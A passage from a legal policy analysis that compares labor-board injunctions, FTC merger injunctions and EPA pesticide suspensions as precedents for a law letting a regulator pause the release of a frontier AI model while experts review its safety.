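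The ruling has made little visible difference in the district courts so far. Bloomberg Government counted nine rulings since June 2024 and put the Board's success rate at 77%, against 78% for petitions authorized between 2013 and 2024. Democratic presidents had appointed six of the nine judges, and Trump had appointed none. But Bloomberg Government also reports that a Trump appointee refused the Parking Systems injunction, so its count appears to leave out that loss, which would bring the Board's record to seven wins in ten.

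One of the wins was against New Vitae, a health care provider. Genova Burns' *Second Court Issues 10(j) Injunction Applying the Stricter Starbucks Standard* (2026) reports that the judge had to examine the evidence more deeply than the old test required and still granted the injunction. Another judge refused an injunction against Laborforce, a staffing company, largely because of the Board's delay, and the Board appealed to the Seventh Circuit.

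Circuits that already used four factors show no clear change. The Ninth Circuit has continued as before, and the court in Laborforce refused an injunction because of delay, which judges could also consider under the earlier four-factor cases. There are too few rulings to say more. The visible effect is in the Sixth Circuit, which replaced its two-part test with a strict version of the four-factor test.

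The number of petitions fell, but the ruling may not be the reason. The NLRB's list shows 17 authorizations in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 7 in 2025 up to November. Seven of the 2023 cases were against Starbucks and none of the later ones were, so the Board authorized 10 petitions against other employers in both 2023 and 2024.

Not every petition the Board authorizes is filed in court. The law firm Frantz Ward counts 17 filed in 2024 and 2025 combined. Jackson Lewis, another firm, counts nine in 2025, which leaves eight for 2024 if both firms define the year the same way. Neither count covers 2026. Proskauer, a third firm, expects fewer injunctions because of the court rulings, the agency's limited resources and a new General Counsel who has not pressed regional offices to seek them.

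The agency also changed its instructions to staff. In September 2025 its acting General Counsel told every regional office to apply the four factors, pay particular attention to irreparable harm and take the employer's defenses into account (Cowen, 2025, *Proceedings Under Section 10(j) of the Act*). He also warned that delay could make an injunction less effective. The Supreme Court's ruling may therefore have led the agency to drop some cases before any judge sees them, which a win rate would not show.

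### A Board that could not decide

Section 10(j) depends on the Board eventually deciding the case, but for most of 2025 the Board had too few members to do so. It needs three, and President Trump's removal of Gwynne Wilcox early that year left two. A district judge ordered her return, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court let the President keep her out while her lawsuit continued, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Board regained a quorum only after the Senate confirmed two new members late in the year.

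The Michigan hospital case shows how the change in standard affected one injunction. The district court ordered the hospital to bargain in October 2024, after an administrative law judge had ruled against it. The hospital appealed the judge's ruling to the Board. The Sixth Circuit threw out the injunction in May 2026, after it had been in force for about 18 months and before the Board had decided the appeal.

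Even a fully staffed Board is slow. In 2021, the average case took 286 days from complaint to a settlement or an administrative law judge's decision, and the Board then took another 305 days to issue its order, according to figures in the Harvard comment. Without a quorum, the wait for a Board order had no end date.

The petitions continued even when the Board lacked a quorum. The NLRB lists four authorizations between May and July 2025, because the Board had delegated the power to authorize petitions to its General Counsel for such periods. The agency could therefore keep asking courts for temporary injunctions pending decisions that the Board could not make without a quorum.

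A pause on an AI model could be prolonged in the same way. If the law made the pause last until the experts ruled, with no end date, a President or Senate that left the experts' seats empty could keep a model off the market indefinitely. An end date would prevent that, but it would let the developer release the model without a ruling if the experts never met. Congress would have to choose between these outcomes when it wrote the law.

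### Attacks on the Board's structure

Employers have also sued to stop the Board's proceedings, arguing that the legal protections against removing its administrative law judges are unconstitutional. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit accepted this argument and halted cases against SpaceX and two other companies, as Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Endures Nursing Home’s Constitutional Attack in 2d Cir* notes. The Second, Third, Sixth and Tenth Circuits require a challenger to show that the protection affected what the agency did, which is much harder.

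An AI developer could try the same thing. If it persuaded a court to halt the experts' review while a pause was in force, neither side could get a decision. The developer would probably challenge the pause at the same time.

The larger change came on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The President had removed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025 without accusing them of wrongdoing. The Court held, 6 to 3, that Congress could not stop him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had let Congress protect such officials from removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the President must control the FTC because it exercises executive power, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court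 Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

*Slaughter* was about the FTC, but Board members have similar protection from removal. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* says the reasoning strongly suggests that courts will strike that protection down too. The Supreme Court has signaled an exception for the Federal Reserve. Its 2025 order on Wilcox, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". A new AI review board would have no such history to support an exception.

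The Board kept working after *Slaughter*. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two members, including a third Republican, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the new majority would reconsider many union-friendly precedents. Such changes are normal at the Board, but they affect injunctions because a judge who has to predict the Board's decision also has to predict its membership.

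For AI, *Slaughter* weakens the case for asking judges to defer. Jackson's argument depended on an expert body that would decide the merits for itself. If the President can dismiss the experts at will, a developer can say that a pause reflects the administration's view of the company, and critics could say the same of a decision to allow a release. It would still help to separate the agency that requests a pause from the experts who review the safety claim, but if both are executive agencies, the same President would control them.

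### What a lower standard would now take

An AI regulator whose statute copied Section 10(j) word for word would have to meet the four-factor test, because "just and proper" no longer has the meaning that many courts gave it for decades. General phrases such as "appropriate relief" would probably lead to the same test. According to the Harvard comment, the ruling will also make interim orders harder to get outside labor law, for other agencies that decide cases themselves, including the Securities and Exchange Commission.

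Congress would therefore have to state in the statute how strong the agency's case must be, in terms a judge could apply. For example, it could require the agency to raise a serious and unresolved question about a named part of the safety claim. Congress would also need to state whose decision the judge is predicting, since the Sixth Circuit also considered the later appeal.

Changing the merits factor alone would not be enough. In *Kerwin*, the Board won on the merits but lost the case because it could not prove the harm. If Congress wanted judges to act on a risk that is serious but not likely, the statute would have to specify what kind of risk is enough and what evidence can establish it.

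Thomas accepted that Congress can depart from the traditional rules, and he cited statutes that do. He might be less willing to accept a law telling judges to adopt the agency's view of the facts and the law. The Harvard comment suggests that a constitutional concern about agencies taking over the work of judges may have influenced the decision, although the Court decided the case on the statute alone. It would be safer for a drafter to lower what the agency must prove and let the judge decide whether the agency has proved it.

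## Merger injunctions: a softer test written into the statute

Congress has already written a lighter test into a statute that works much like Section 10(j). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust law, and like the Board it has its own administrative law judges and decides cases itself. According to Mondaq, when the FTC objects to a merger, it has usually opened a case in its own tribunal to ban the merger permanently and asked a federal court to keep the companies apart in the meantime. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1973, governs the court request.

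The Clayton Act forbids a merger if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the FTC must show a reasonable probability of harm that has not happened yet. An AI regulator trying to stop a release would also be arguing about future harm.

### The test in the statute

The FTC can go to court when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking, or about to break, a law it enforces. The judge then applies a separate test from the U.S. Code and may grant an injunction if, "weighing the equities and considering the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", doing so would be in the public interest. The "equities" are the interests that an order would help or harm.

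The table compares this test with the ordinary one. The last column follows *Federal Trade Commission v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp.* (2026), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about two heart-valve makers.

| Factor | Four-factor test | Section 13(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the merits | Must be likely | The FTC can meet the standard by raising serious questions |
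| Irreparable harm | Must be likely | The FTC does not have to show it |
| Balance of hardships | The judge weighs each side's losses | The companies' private losses count for less and cannot alone defeat a case that is likely to succeed |
| Public interest | A separate factor | The overall test, with antitrust enforcement weighing in favor of an order |

The statute also answers whose decision the judge is predicting, a question the Sixth Circuit had to work out for itself in the Michigan hospital case. In *Edwards*, Judge Contreras took "ultimate success" to mean success in the FTC's own trial.

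Competition Policy International (2009) explains why the test leaves out irreparable harm. If the agency can probably show that a company is breaking the law, courts presume that the public will suffer. This makes sense for mergers because a merger is illegal when it is likely to reduce competition, which is itself the harm. The presumption would be weaker under an AI statute that only required developers to submit an adequate safety claim, since a developer could submit a poor claim for a harmless model.

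Section 13(b) lets the court act "without bond", which adds little today because Rule 65 already exempts federal agencies. If the FTC wins an injunction before filing an administrative complaint, it must file one within a period set by the judge, at most 20 days, or the injunction ends. Under Section 10(j), the complaint has to come first. The FTC's version would suit an AI regulator that learned of a launch only two days ahead, but the deadline does not limit how long the agency takes to finish its case.

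### What counts as a serious question

The best-known reading of Section 13(b) comes from *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. H.J. Heinz Co.* (2001), a case about a merger of baby-food makers. Heinz agreed in February 2000 to combine with the owner of Beech-Nut, and a district judge refused to stop the deal. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit reversed him and held that the FTC meets its burden by raising questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that the agency should investigate and decide them first.

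Competition Policy International traces that wording to *Hamilton Watch*, a 1953 Second Circuit case. Under that decision, a plaintiff could get an injunction by raising serious questions about the merits only if the balance of hardships tipped decidedly its way. The Ninth Circuit later required much the same in the Montana logging case. Courts applying Section 13(b) kept the low standard on the merits but did not require the FTC to prove that the hardships were so one-sided.

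Judges have disagreed about how little the FTC must show to get an injunction. When the D.C. Circuit considered the grocer Whole Foods' purchase of a rival, the three judges, Brown, Tatel and Kavanaugh (2008), each wrote separately, and Kavanaugh dissented. Brown wrote that district judges should not "rubber-stamp an injunction whenever the FTC provides some threshold evidence", but should also consider the companies' evidence and require a stronger case from the FTC if the equities favor the merger.

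In *Likelihood of Success is Still Part of the Law, Even Under 13(b)*, Denis (2009) went further and argued that the FTC must show as much on the merits as any other litigant. Denis had represented Whole Foods in the appeal, but he has a point about the text, because Congress wrote "likelihood of ultimate success" in Section 13(b) and judges added the phrase "serious questions".

The FTC can also lose under the lighter test. In May 2025, Judge Collins's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *FTC v. Microsoft Corp.* (2025) affirmed a district judge's refusal to stop Microsoft from buying the video game company Activision Blizzard. *Microsoft-Activision US appeal ruling cements hurdle for vertical merger challenges* (Fortes, 2025) reports that the court clarified the "serious questions" standard and stressed that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy.

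### Merger cases since *Starbucks*

Merging companies quickly tried to use *Starbucks* against the FTC. Microsoft raised it in the Ninth Circuit four days after the ruling, according to *Microsoft Says Starbucks Ruling Hurts FTC's Activision Case* (Foretek, 2024). The following May, the court still described Section 13(b) as placing "a lighter burden" on the FTC than on private litigants, because the agency need not show irreparable harm.

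In August 2024, the fashion companies Tapestry and Capri argued in New York that any federal agency now had to make a "clear showing" that it was likely to succeed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Spars With Tapestry, Capri Over Legal Test for Merger Freeze*. The FTC replied that *Starbucks* was about a different statute. On October 24, Judge Rochon stopped the merger. Holland & Knight (2024) report that she found both a likelihood of ultimate success and equities that favored an injunction, the two factors Section 13(b) mentions.

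In December 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon addressed the question more fully in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kroger Company*, a case involving the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons. Judge Nelson explained that Section 10(j) uses only the phrase "just and proper", while Section 13(b) explicitly changes the usual test by listing what the judge must consider. She also relied on a House report showing that Congress knew the traditional test required irreparable damage and меant to depart from it. Section 13(b) therefore satisfies the clear-command rule in *Starbucks*, at least for irreparable harm.

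In *Edwards*, decided in January 2026, Judge Contreras still used the *Heinz* standard. Edwards had agreed in July 2024 to buy both companies that were testing a new type of heart valve in US patients. It completed one purchase, and the FTC sued to stop the other, of JenaValve. The companies objected that the FTC had invented a market, since no valve of this type was yet on sale in the United States for the target disease. The judge found that the companies were already competing to develop one.

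The decision should encourage a regulator that wants to act before a product launches. But the judge assessed competition that already existed, using the companies' documents and testimony from their executives. A regulator predicting what people will do with a new model would have less evidence to present.

These rulings support the omission of irreparable harm more firmly than the "serious questions" standard. In *Tapestry*, *Kroger* and *Edwards*, the judge found the FTC likely to succeed, so none of the injunctions depended on serious questions alone. A company with a closer case could still argue that judges added "serious questions", like "reasonable cause", to a statute that does not contain it. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in *Whole Foods*, joined the majority in *Starbucks*. Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by writing "serious questions" into the text.

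### How the Kroger merger ended

Kroger announced on October 14, 2022 that it would buy Albertsons for about $24.6 billion. The FTC opened its own case on February 26, 2024 and sued the same day, joined by eight states and the District of Columbia. The next day, the companies agreed to a temporary restraining order that kept them from merging until five days after the judge's ruling.

The judge first proposed a hearing in early May. The companies wanted more time because, their lawyer said, the preliminary injunction would be "the whole ballgame". The judge moved the hearing to August 26. It lasted 15 days and included 33 fact witnesses and 10 experts.

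She granted the injunction on December 10, nine and a half months after the FTC sued. She wrote that "[a]n injunction simply pauses the merger" and that the companies could complete it later if the FTC's own judge found it lawful. The companies called off the merger the next day.

The federal injunction was one of the reasons the companies gave for dropping the merger. A Washington state court also permanently banned the merger on the same day as the injunction, so even a win before the FTC would not have been enough.

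The states also asked the companies to pay their legal fees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon granted the request in February 2026, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kroger Company*. Judge Nelson had described the injunction as a pause when she issued it, but she now reasoned that the states had won a change that "is final", because the merger would not go ahead and nobody could still decide the case against them.

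Other companies have given up just as readily:

- *Heinz*: the D.C. Circuit doubted that an injunction would "kill this merger". Judge Robertson, who had the case in the district court, noted that Heinz abandoned it within hours of the ruling.
- *Tapestry*: the deal collapsed before the end of 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Gains Clout as Antitrust Venue as Handbag Deal Crumbles* (2024) reported. The FTC had scheduled its own trial for December 9.
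- *Edwards*: the companies abandoned the purchase within about a month, according to Oliver and Zhang (2026), in *Court Sides with FTC in Edwards/JenaValve Merger Challenge*. The FTC's trial was due to begin on April 8, 2026, and the FTC's *In the Matter of Edwards Lifesciences Corporation and JenaValve Technology, Inc.* lists the case as closed.

Four cases are too few to establish a rate. Kroger's lawyer told the judge that preliminary rulings had settled "all but a tiny fraction" of FTC merger challenges over 30 years, but gave no count and made the claim while asking for more time to prepare. The lawyer also said the FTC routinely opens its own trial and then suspends it while the court considers the injunction.

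A court's refusal to block a merger can also settle the dispute. In November 2025, a Chicago judge declined to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration FTC's First Merger Challenge Fails as Court Accepts Parties' "Fix"* (2025) reports that GTCR then announced it would complete the purchase promptly. In the Microsoft case, the FTC's own proceeding was still pending 17 months after the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal.

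Some judges blame the companies themselves. In 2016 the Third Circuit told two Pennsylvania hospitals that if their merger made economic sense now, it would still make sense after the FTC had approved it. This reasoning is too simple when one company is running out of money. JenaValve had relied on funding from Edwards and would have had only one or two months of cash once the deal ended. Judge Contreras thought it could find another buyer or investor, but it could hardly have waited for the FTC's trial and an appeal.

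An interim order that ends the dispute is in effect a final decision based on the evidence gathered for an interim hearing. In *Kroger* that evidence was extensive, but the companies had to ask for time to assemble it.

### Would a paused model be released later?

A delay would be less likely to make a developer abandon a release than to make a merging company abandon a deal. A merger requires both companies to still want the deal and agree on its terms. A developer already owns its model and can keep it on its servers at little cost.

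The developer would more likely withdraw the model and submit a newer one. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready to hold back in the same month that it launched GPT-6 Astra. If a pause lasted as long as the *Kroger* litigation, few customers would still want the paused model by the end. If the developer did replace it, the experts might never rule on the original safety claim.

The developer would lose less than Kroger did, because it could use what it had learned in its next model. But withdrawing the old model would also let it avoid an unfavorable ruling. Congress could prevent that by letting the experts finish their review anyway and by extending the pause to any new model whose safety claim relies on the same disputed tests.

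A later release is realistic only if the experts' review takes weeks, so a quick ruling on the pause would help less if the review then took a year. The judge would also be under pressure to go slowly, as in *Kroger*, if everyone expected the preliminary ruling to decide whether the model was ever released. Judge Nelson could wait until August because the companies had agreed not to merge in the meantime. If an AI developer refused to wait, the regulator would need a restraining order that lasted far longer than the usual 14 days.

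Merger law also gives judges a way to measure the danger. The FTC first shows that a merger would leave too much of a market with too few companies. That creates a presumption of harm, which the merging companies must rebut with evidence. An AI statute could likewise presume that a model is dangerous if it passes a specified test of hacking ability, and require the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough.

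Part of the *Kroger* decision shows what happens without such a measure. The FTC and the states argued that the merger would also hurt unionized grocery workers, who could no longer play one chain off against the other in wage talks. Judge Nelson found this plausible and more convincing than the companies' reply. She still ruled the evidence insufficient, because nobody had modeled the effect on wages or explained how large a loss of competition would count as "substantial". An AI regulator that had a plausible account of harm but no agreed way to measure it could lose for the same reason, even under a lenient test.

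A judge can sometimes allow a transaction with conditions instead of blocking it. The D.C. Circuit's 1981 *Weyerhaeuser* opinion describes a "hold separate" order, under which a paper company could buy a mill but had to keep the mill's management, production and prices independent until the FTC decided the case. The nearest equivalent for AI would let a developer serve a limited group of approved customers during the review. That would reduce the developer's losses and give it a reason to see the review through. But it would do little to reduce the risk that one of those customers misuses the model, or that the model causes harm inside the developer's own systems.

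The FTC has started to skip the interim stage. On August 14, 2026, it won a permanent injunction against Henkel's $725 million purchase of the company that makes Liquid Nails, a construction adhesive. *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks* (Nagley, 2026) calls this the first success of a strategy in which the agency tries the whole case in federal court. The FTC described it as a "new approach" that makes its own proceedings unnecessary, according to Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel's Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026). The agency has to prove its case to get a permanent order, so it gives up the lighter test. An AI regulator that followed this approach would avoid ending a dispute on interim evidence, but a judge would then have to decide whether the model was safe.

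## Pesticide suspensions: banning a product while its safety is tried

Under US pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), rather than a judge, decides whether a product is safe. The EPA can ban a pesticide on its own authority and hold a hearing on the danger. A court becomes involved only if someone challenges the agency's action.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a manufacturer to register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it. To get this registration, which is a license, the manufacturer must show that normal use will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". That standard covers harm to people and requires the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. Section 6 of the Act governs what happens when a registered pesticide begins to look dangerous.

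### Cancellation, suspension and emergency suspension

Cancellation ends a registration permanently. An ordinary suspension bans the pesticide while the cancellation case continues. An emergency suspension bans it immediately, before any hearing. The table follows the text of Section 6 in the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*.

| | Cancellation | Ordinary suspension | Emergency suspension |
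|---|---|---|---|
| What the EPA must find | The pesticide appears to cause unreasonable adverse effects | A ban is necessary to prevent an "imminent hazard" | An emergency leaves no time for a hearing first |
| When the ban starts | 30 days after notice, or after a hearing if someone affected asks for one | After a hearing, or without one if the manufacturer doesn't ask within five days | Immediately, even before the EPA notifies the manufacturer |
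| Deadlines | Final order within 90 days of the end of the hearing | Hearing starts within five days of the request; recommendation ten days after the evidence closes; final order seven days later | Same hearing timetable, but the ban stays in force meanwhile |
| Link to the main case | This is the main case | The EPA must already have started cancellation, or start it at the same time | The order expires unless the EPA starts cancellation within 90 days |

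In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum*, Judge Harvey (1979), a federal trial judge in Michigan, compared these procedures to a permanent injunction, a preliminary injunction and a temporary restraining order. But the EPA issues its orders itself, without having to meet the four-factor test, and a manufacturer that wants to stop a ban has to go to court. If the manufacturer challenges an emergency order, the district judge decides only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, and whether the EPA followed the required procedures.

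A contested cancellation can take several years, according to CropLife's *EPA Issues Emergency Order to Stop Use of Pesticide DCPA*. Suspension is faster, but the Act doesn't limit how long the hearing itself may last. In 1974 the EPA announced that it intended to suspend a pesticide and issued the order 60 days later. In a similar case the next year, the order took almost five months.

Only the manufacturer can demand a suspension hearing, as a Justice Department brief points out. Farmers who depend on the product cannot.

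### What counts as an imminent hazard

Under the U.S. Code (2008), a pesticide poses an imminent hazard when its continued use during cancellation proceedings "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects". The D.C. Circuit interpreted this standard in several lawsuits that the Environmental Defense Fund filed in the 1970s.

In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund asked the EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides that farmers used mainly on corn. The EPA began cancellation proceedings the following March but refused to suspend the insecticides in the meantime, and the group sued. Judge Leventhal (1972), writing for the court in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, warned against reserving the term "imminent hazard" for a crisis. He wrote that it was enough to show a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be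 experienced during the year or two" that the agency's proceedings would realistically take.

Under this test, the case for a ban depends partly on how slow the agency is. People might accept a danger for a month but not for two years. That makes sense for protecting the public, but it also lets an agency justify more bans by working slowly.

Leventhal approved of weighing a pesticide's benefits as well as its dangers. The EPA had promised to do so but then discussed only the dangers, so the court sent the decision back for a better explanation. Leventhal also suggested that the EPA consider banning only some uses or capping the amount farmers could use.

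Because a suspension decision is a "preliminary assessment", the court required only that the EPA have "respectable scientific authority" on its side, even if other respectable scientists disagreed. This rule helped the EPA defend its refusal to act in 1972 and a ban in 1975.

The statute may require even less than the court did, because it defines "unreasonable adverse effects" to include any unreasonable risk, whereas Leventhal's test refers to serious harm. A small chance of disaster from a frontier model could be an unreasonable risk without being a substantial likelihood of harm. A legislature that wanted to cover such a model would therefore do better to copy the statute's wording than the court's test.

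### Aldrin and dieldrin: cancer in mice

After the 1972 ruling, the EPA reconsidered and again refused to suspend aldrin and dieldrin. The cancellation hearing began in August 1973 and was still under way a year later. On August 2, 1974, the EPA announced that it intended to suspend both pesticides, and it did so on October 1.

Judge Leventhal (1975), in another decision called *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, explains what had changed. Pathologists had re-examined slides from three government studies of the early 1960s. Better chemical analysis had found more dieldrin in food than the EPA had expected. Shell, the only US manufacturer, was threatening to start production for the 1975 season.

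The EPA relied mainly on evidence that the pesticides caused cancer in five strains of mice, and saw a "strong probability" that they also did so in rats. It had no good study of people and could not easily get one. The EPA found dieldrin in at least 96% of the human fat samples it tested each year from 1970 to 1972, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.

Shell argued that mice develop liver tumors unusually easily and that nobody could say how much dieldrin was dangerous to a person. The court answered that respected research institutions relied on mice and that some of the strains in these tests were unusually resistant to such tumors. It accepted that the estimate for humans was imprecise, but held that the animal evidence showed a substantial likelihood of harm.

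Cancer takes years to develop, so few people would have fallen ill during the hearing, but the court treated exposure during those months as enough to justify suspension. An AI regulator could similarly argue that letting people use a model to find software flaws does harm now, even if the attacks come later. The comparison is imperfect because software companies may fix the flaws before anyone exploits them.

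The court upheld the suspension but told the EPA to reconsider one exception. The agency had let people keep selling and using stock that Shell had already made, assuming that little of it was left.

### Why the manufacturer has to prove safety

The next dispute, over heptachlor and chlordane, shows how important the burden of proof can be. These insecticides were used on corn, lawns and gardens, and EPA surveys had found their residues in the fat of more than 90% of Americans. After a suspension hearing in 1975, the agency's administrative law judge recommended against a ban. He was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in laboratory animals.

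The head of the EPA overruled him 12 days later, on December 24, and suspended most uses. The manufacturer, Velsicol, objected that the agency had not proved an imminent hazard. Velsicol relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in a November 1976 decision reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). The EPA must first present evidence of danger. The manufacturer must then persuade the agency that the pesticide is safe enough to stay on the market and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

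The court reasoned that an applicant's duty to show that its pesticide is safe doesn't end when the EPA grants the required license, and that the manufacturer usually knows more about its product than the agency does. It also reasoned that if the EPA had to prove the danger before suspending a pesticide, the agency could not protect the public while it gathered fuller evidence.

Velsicol's failure to produce evidence undermined its objection to the animal tests. The animals had eaten the chemicals, while gardeners mostly inhaled them or got them on their skin, so Velsicol said the tests proved nothing about gardeners. The court replied that once the EPA had shown a danger from one kind of exposure, and had found the chemicals in human tissue, the company had to explain why other kinds would be safe. Velsicol had not offered even a theory of why they would be.

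The EPA still allowed some minor uses, such as treating pineapples, because exposure was low and growers generally had no effective substitute. It also gave corn farmers until August 1976 to change their methods. According to the EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk*, a ban on all four insecticides would reduce the country's corn crop by at most 0.4%.

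### 2,4,5-T: a ban based on a disputed study

On February 28, 1979, the EPA used its emergency power for the first time. It banned the weedkiller 2,4,5-T in forests, on pasture and along rights-of-way such as those for power lines, just before the spring spraying season. It also banned most uses of a similar product, Silvex.

The case began when nine women near Alsea, Oregon, told the EPA that they had miscarried after forestry spraying. Ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynecologists, looked at their cases and found no proven link. The EPA then commissioned a larger study from Colorado State University. The researchers compared hospital records from 1972 to 1977 in the sprayed region with those in a region of eastern Oregon. They found more miscarriages in the sprayed region, with a peak in June, two or three months after the heaviest spraying. They cautioned that this correlation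 did not prove that the spraying caused the miscarriages.

The EPA also had animal evidence on TCDD, a contaminant in both weedkillers. In a study by Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer of 2,4,5-T, more rat pups died in some generations after exposure to as little as a billionth of a gram of TCDD per kilogram of body weight a day.

Dow and 20 other plaintiffs sued within a week. Judge Harvey heard four days of evidence and ruled on April 12, six weeks after the ban. The Act does not define an "emergency", so he adapted Leventhal's test and asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months a suspension hearing would take. He told courts to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what benefits the public would lose, and how much the EPA knew when it acted.

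Dow raised substantial criticisms of the Oregon study. The researchers had counted only miscarriages treated in hospitals, and doctors in one region may have sent women to hospital more often than doctors in the other. Some women in the comparison region had gone to hospitals in Idaho that the study left out. Dow's experts also said the result could depend on a single unusual month, June 1976.

Harvey agreed that some of these points cast serious doubt on the study. But Dow had to show that the EPA's conclusion completely lacked foundation, and Dow had little hard data of its own. Harvey upheld the ban "with great reluctance" and said he would not have ordered it himself on the same information.

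Because Harvey deferred to the EPA, Dow could show that the main new study was weak and still lose. The ruling is easier to defend because the order was due to last only about four months and the EPA had found that other weedkillers were available. However, The Press' *Hearings begin on 2,4,5-T ban* (1979) reported that Dow denied there was any adequate alternative. A court today might defer less to the EPA. Harvey deferred to its reading of the word "emergency", but the Sixth Circuit's recent hospital decision shows that judges now interpret such terms for themselves.

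### DCPA: nine years without a required study

In August 2024 the EPA issued an emergency suspension of DCPA, or Dacthal, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. It was the agency's most recent emergency suspension and, according to EPA (2024), its first in almost 40 years. The order in the Federal Register (2024) is organized around the five considerations that Harvey listed in 1979.

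Earlier research had suggested that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 the EPA told the manufacturer, AMVAC, to study DCPA's effects on thyroid hormones in mothers and their young. AMVAC sent a preliminary report in 2021. In April 2022 the EPA started a separate procedure to suspend the main ingredient because AMVAC still had not submitted the study. AMVAC submitted it that August.

The study found that 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day disrupted thyroid hormones in fetal rats. Ten times that dose had no such effect on their mothers. The EPA estimated that some workers who handled DCPA were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. A pregnant worker could therefore feel well while the chemical harmed her child's brain development, and years later nobody would be likely to trace the damage to a pesticide.

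AMVAC withdrew some versions of the product, stopped selling the last one in April 2024 and proposed new rules for farmworkers. The EPA normally wanted exposure to be at least 100 times lower than the highest dose that had no effect in the study. Limiting how much each worker handled a day would have made exposure 98 times lower, but the EPA could not reliably check that workers obeyed the limit. It also could not enforce AMVAC's promise to stop selling, and farmers still had supplies.

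The order took effect when it was signed and banned all use of DCPA. Some growers of crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their revenue, but the EPA expected almost no effect on shoppers.

The evidence for this ban looks stronger than the evidence against 2,4,5-T because it came from a study designed to answer the question. The delay is harder to defend, since AMVAC could keep selling DCPA for years without supplying the study, and the EPA then took two more years to declare an emergency. Requiring a company to prove its product is safe achieves little if it can keep selling the product without doing so.

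### The manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers and farmers complained most about losing a product before anyone had heard their side. Harvey answered that Congress wanted dangerous pesticides removed quickly and that a suspension hearing served only to gather information for the agency. But the hearing also gives a company its first real chance to show that the agency has made a mistake.

A later case shows the objection can succeed. In October 1986 the EPA issued an emergency suspension of dinoseb, a weedkiller farmers had used for nearly 40 years, because preliminary studies suggested it could cause birth defects and make men sterile. Growers in the Pacific Northwest said they had no substitute and could lose $39.2 million in crops in a year. A judge let them keep using it under 12 conditions, as Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit recounts. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit held the suspension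 invalid, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Love v. Thomas* (1988).

The growers had not shown that dinoseb was safe. The EPA cancelled its registrations in June 1988 while allowing some use of existing stocks, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*. An interim ban can therefore be unlawful even when the agency's concern later leads to a permanent ban. In the DCPA order, the EPA cited the dinoseb case for the need to make a "rough and ready balancing" of health risks against economic benefits.

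Shell had also complained that its suspension hearing was rushed. The EPA's lawyers could reuse evidence from the long cancellation hearing, while Shell had only weeks to prepare its answer. The court was unsympathetic because Shell had used only eight and a half of the 12 days it was given.

Finally, Shell objected that the staff arguing the cancellation case had privately urged the head of the EPA to start a suspension case, which he would then decide. Leventhal allowed this because the staff and the EPA head had discussed only whether to start the suspension case. He noted that Congress had required different people to start and decide cases at just one agency, the National Labor Relations Board. Even there, the members who authorize an injunction request later decide the case.

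### What carries over to AI

An AI statute could borrow the rule that an emergency order expires unless the agency starts the main case within 90 days. Like the FTC's 20-day rule, this deadline would not limit how long the case lasts.

Partial bans would carry over well to AI models. A regulator could stop a model's use for hacking-related work and leave the rest of the service running, if the developer could reliably separate the two. The DCPA case suggests judging a developer's offer to restrict certain uses by whether the regulator can check that the developer is keeping its promise.

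The pesticide cases also suggest how a court could weigh a model's benefits. Courts compared a pesticide with its substitutes. Under the same approach, a developer could not count as benefits the things customers could already do with an older model. The developer might answer that a rival's equally dangerous model would take its place. Shell made a similar argument about heptachlor, and the court replied that the EPA did not have to address every hazard at once.

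The license is harder to copy because no US agency licenses frontier models. A pesticide manufacturer bears the burden of proof largely because it must justify its license. Congress could put the same burden on AI developers without requiring a license, since the Administrative Procedure Act allows other statutes to change its general rule on who bears the burden. But the regulator would still need the power to demand tests before release, as the EPA demanded the thyroid study.

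Farmers had used 2,4,5-T and dinoseb for decades before the EPA suspended them, which gave researchers time to collect evidence from ordinary use. Licensing, rather than suspension, holds back a new pesticide. A pause on an unreleased AI model would have to hold back a new product, as licensing does, and keep it off the market while its safety is tried, as suspension does.

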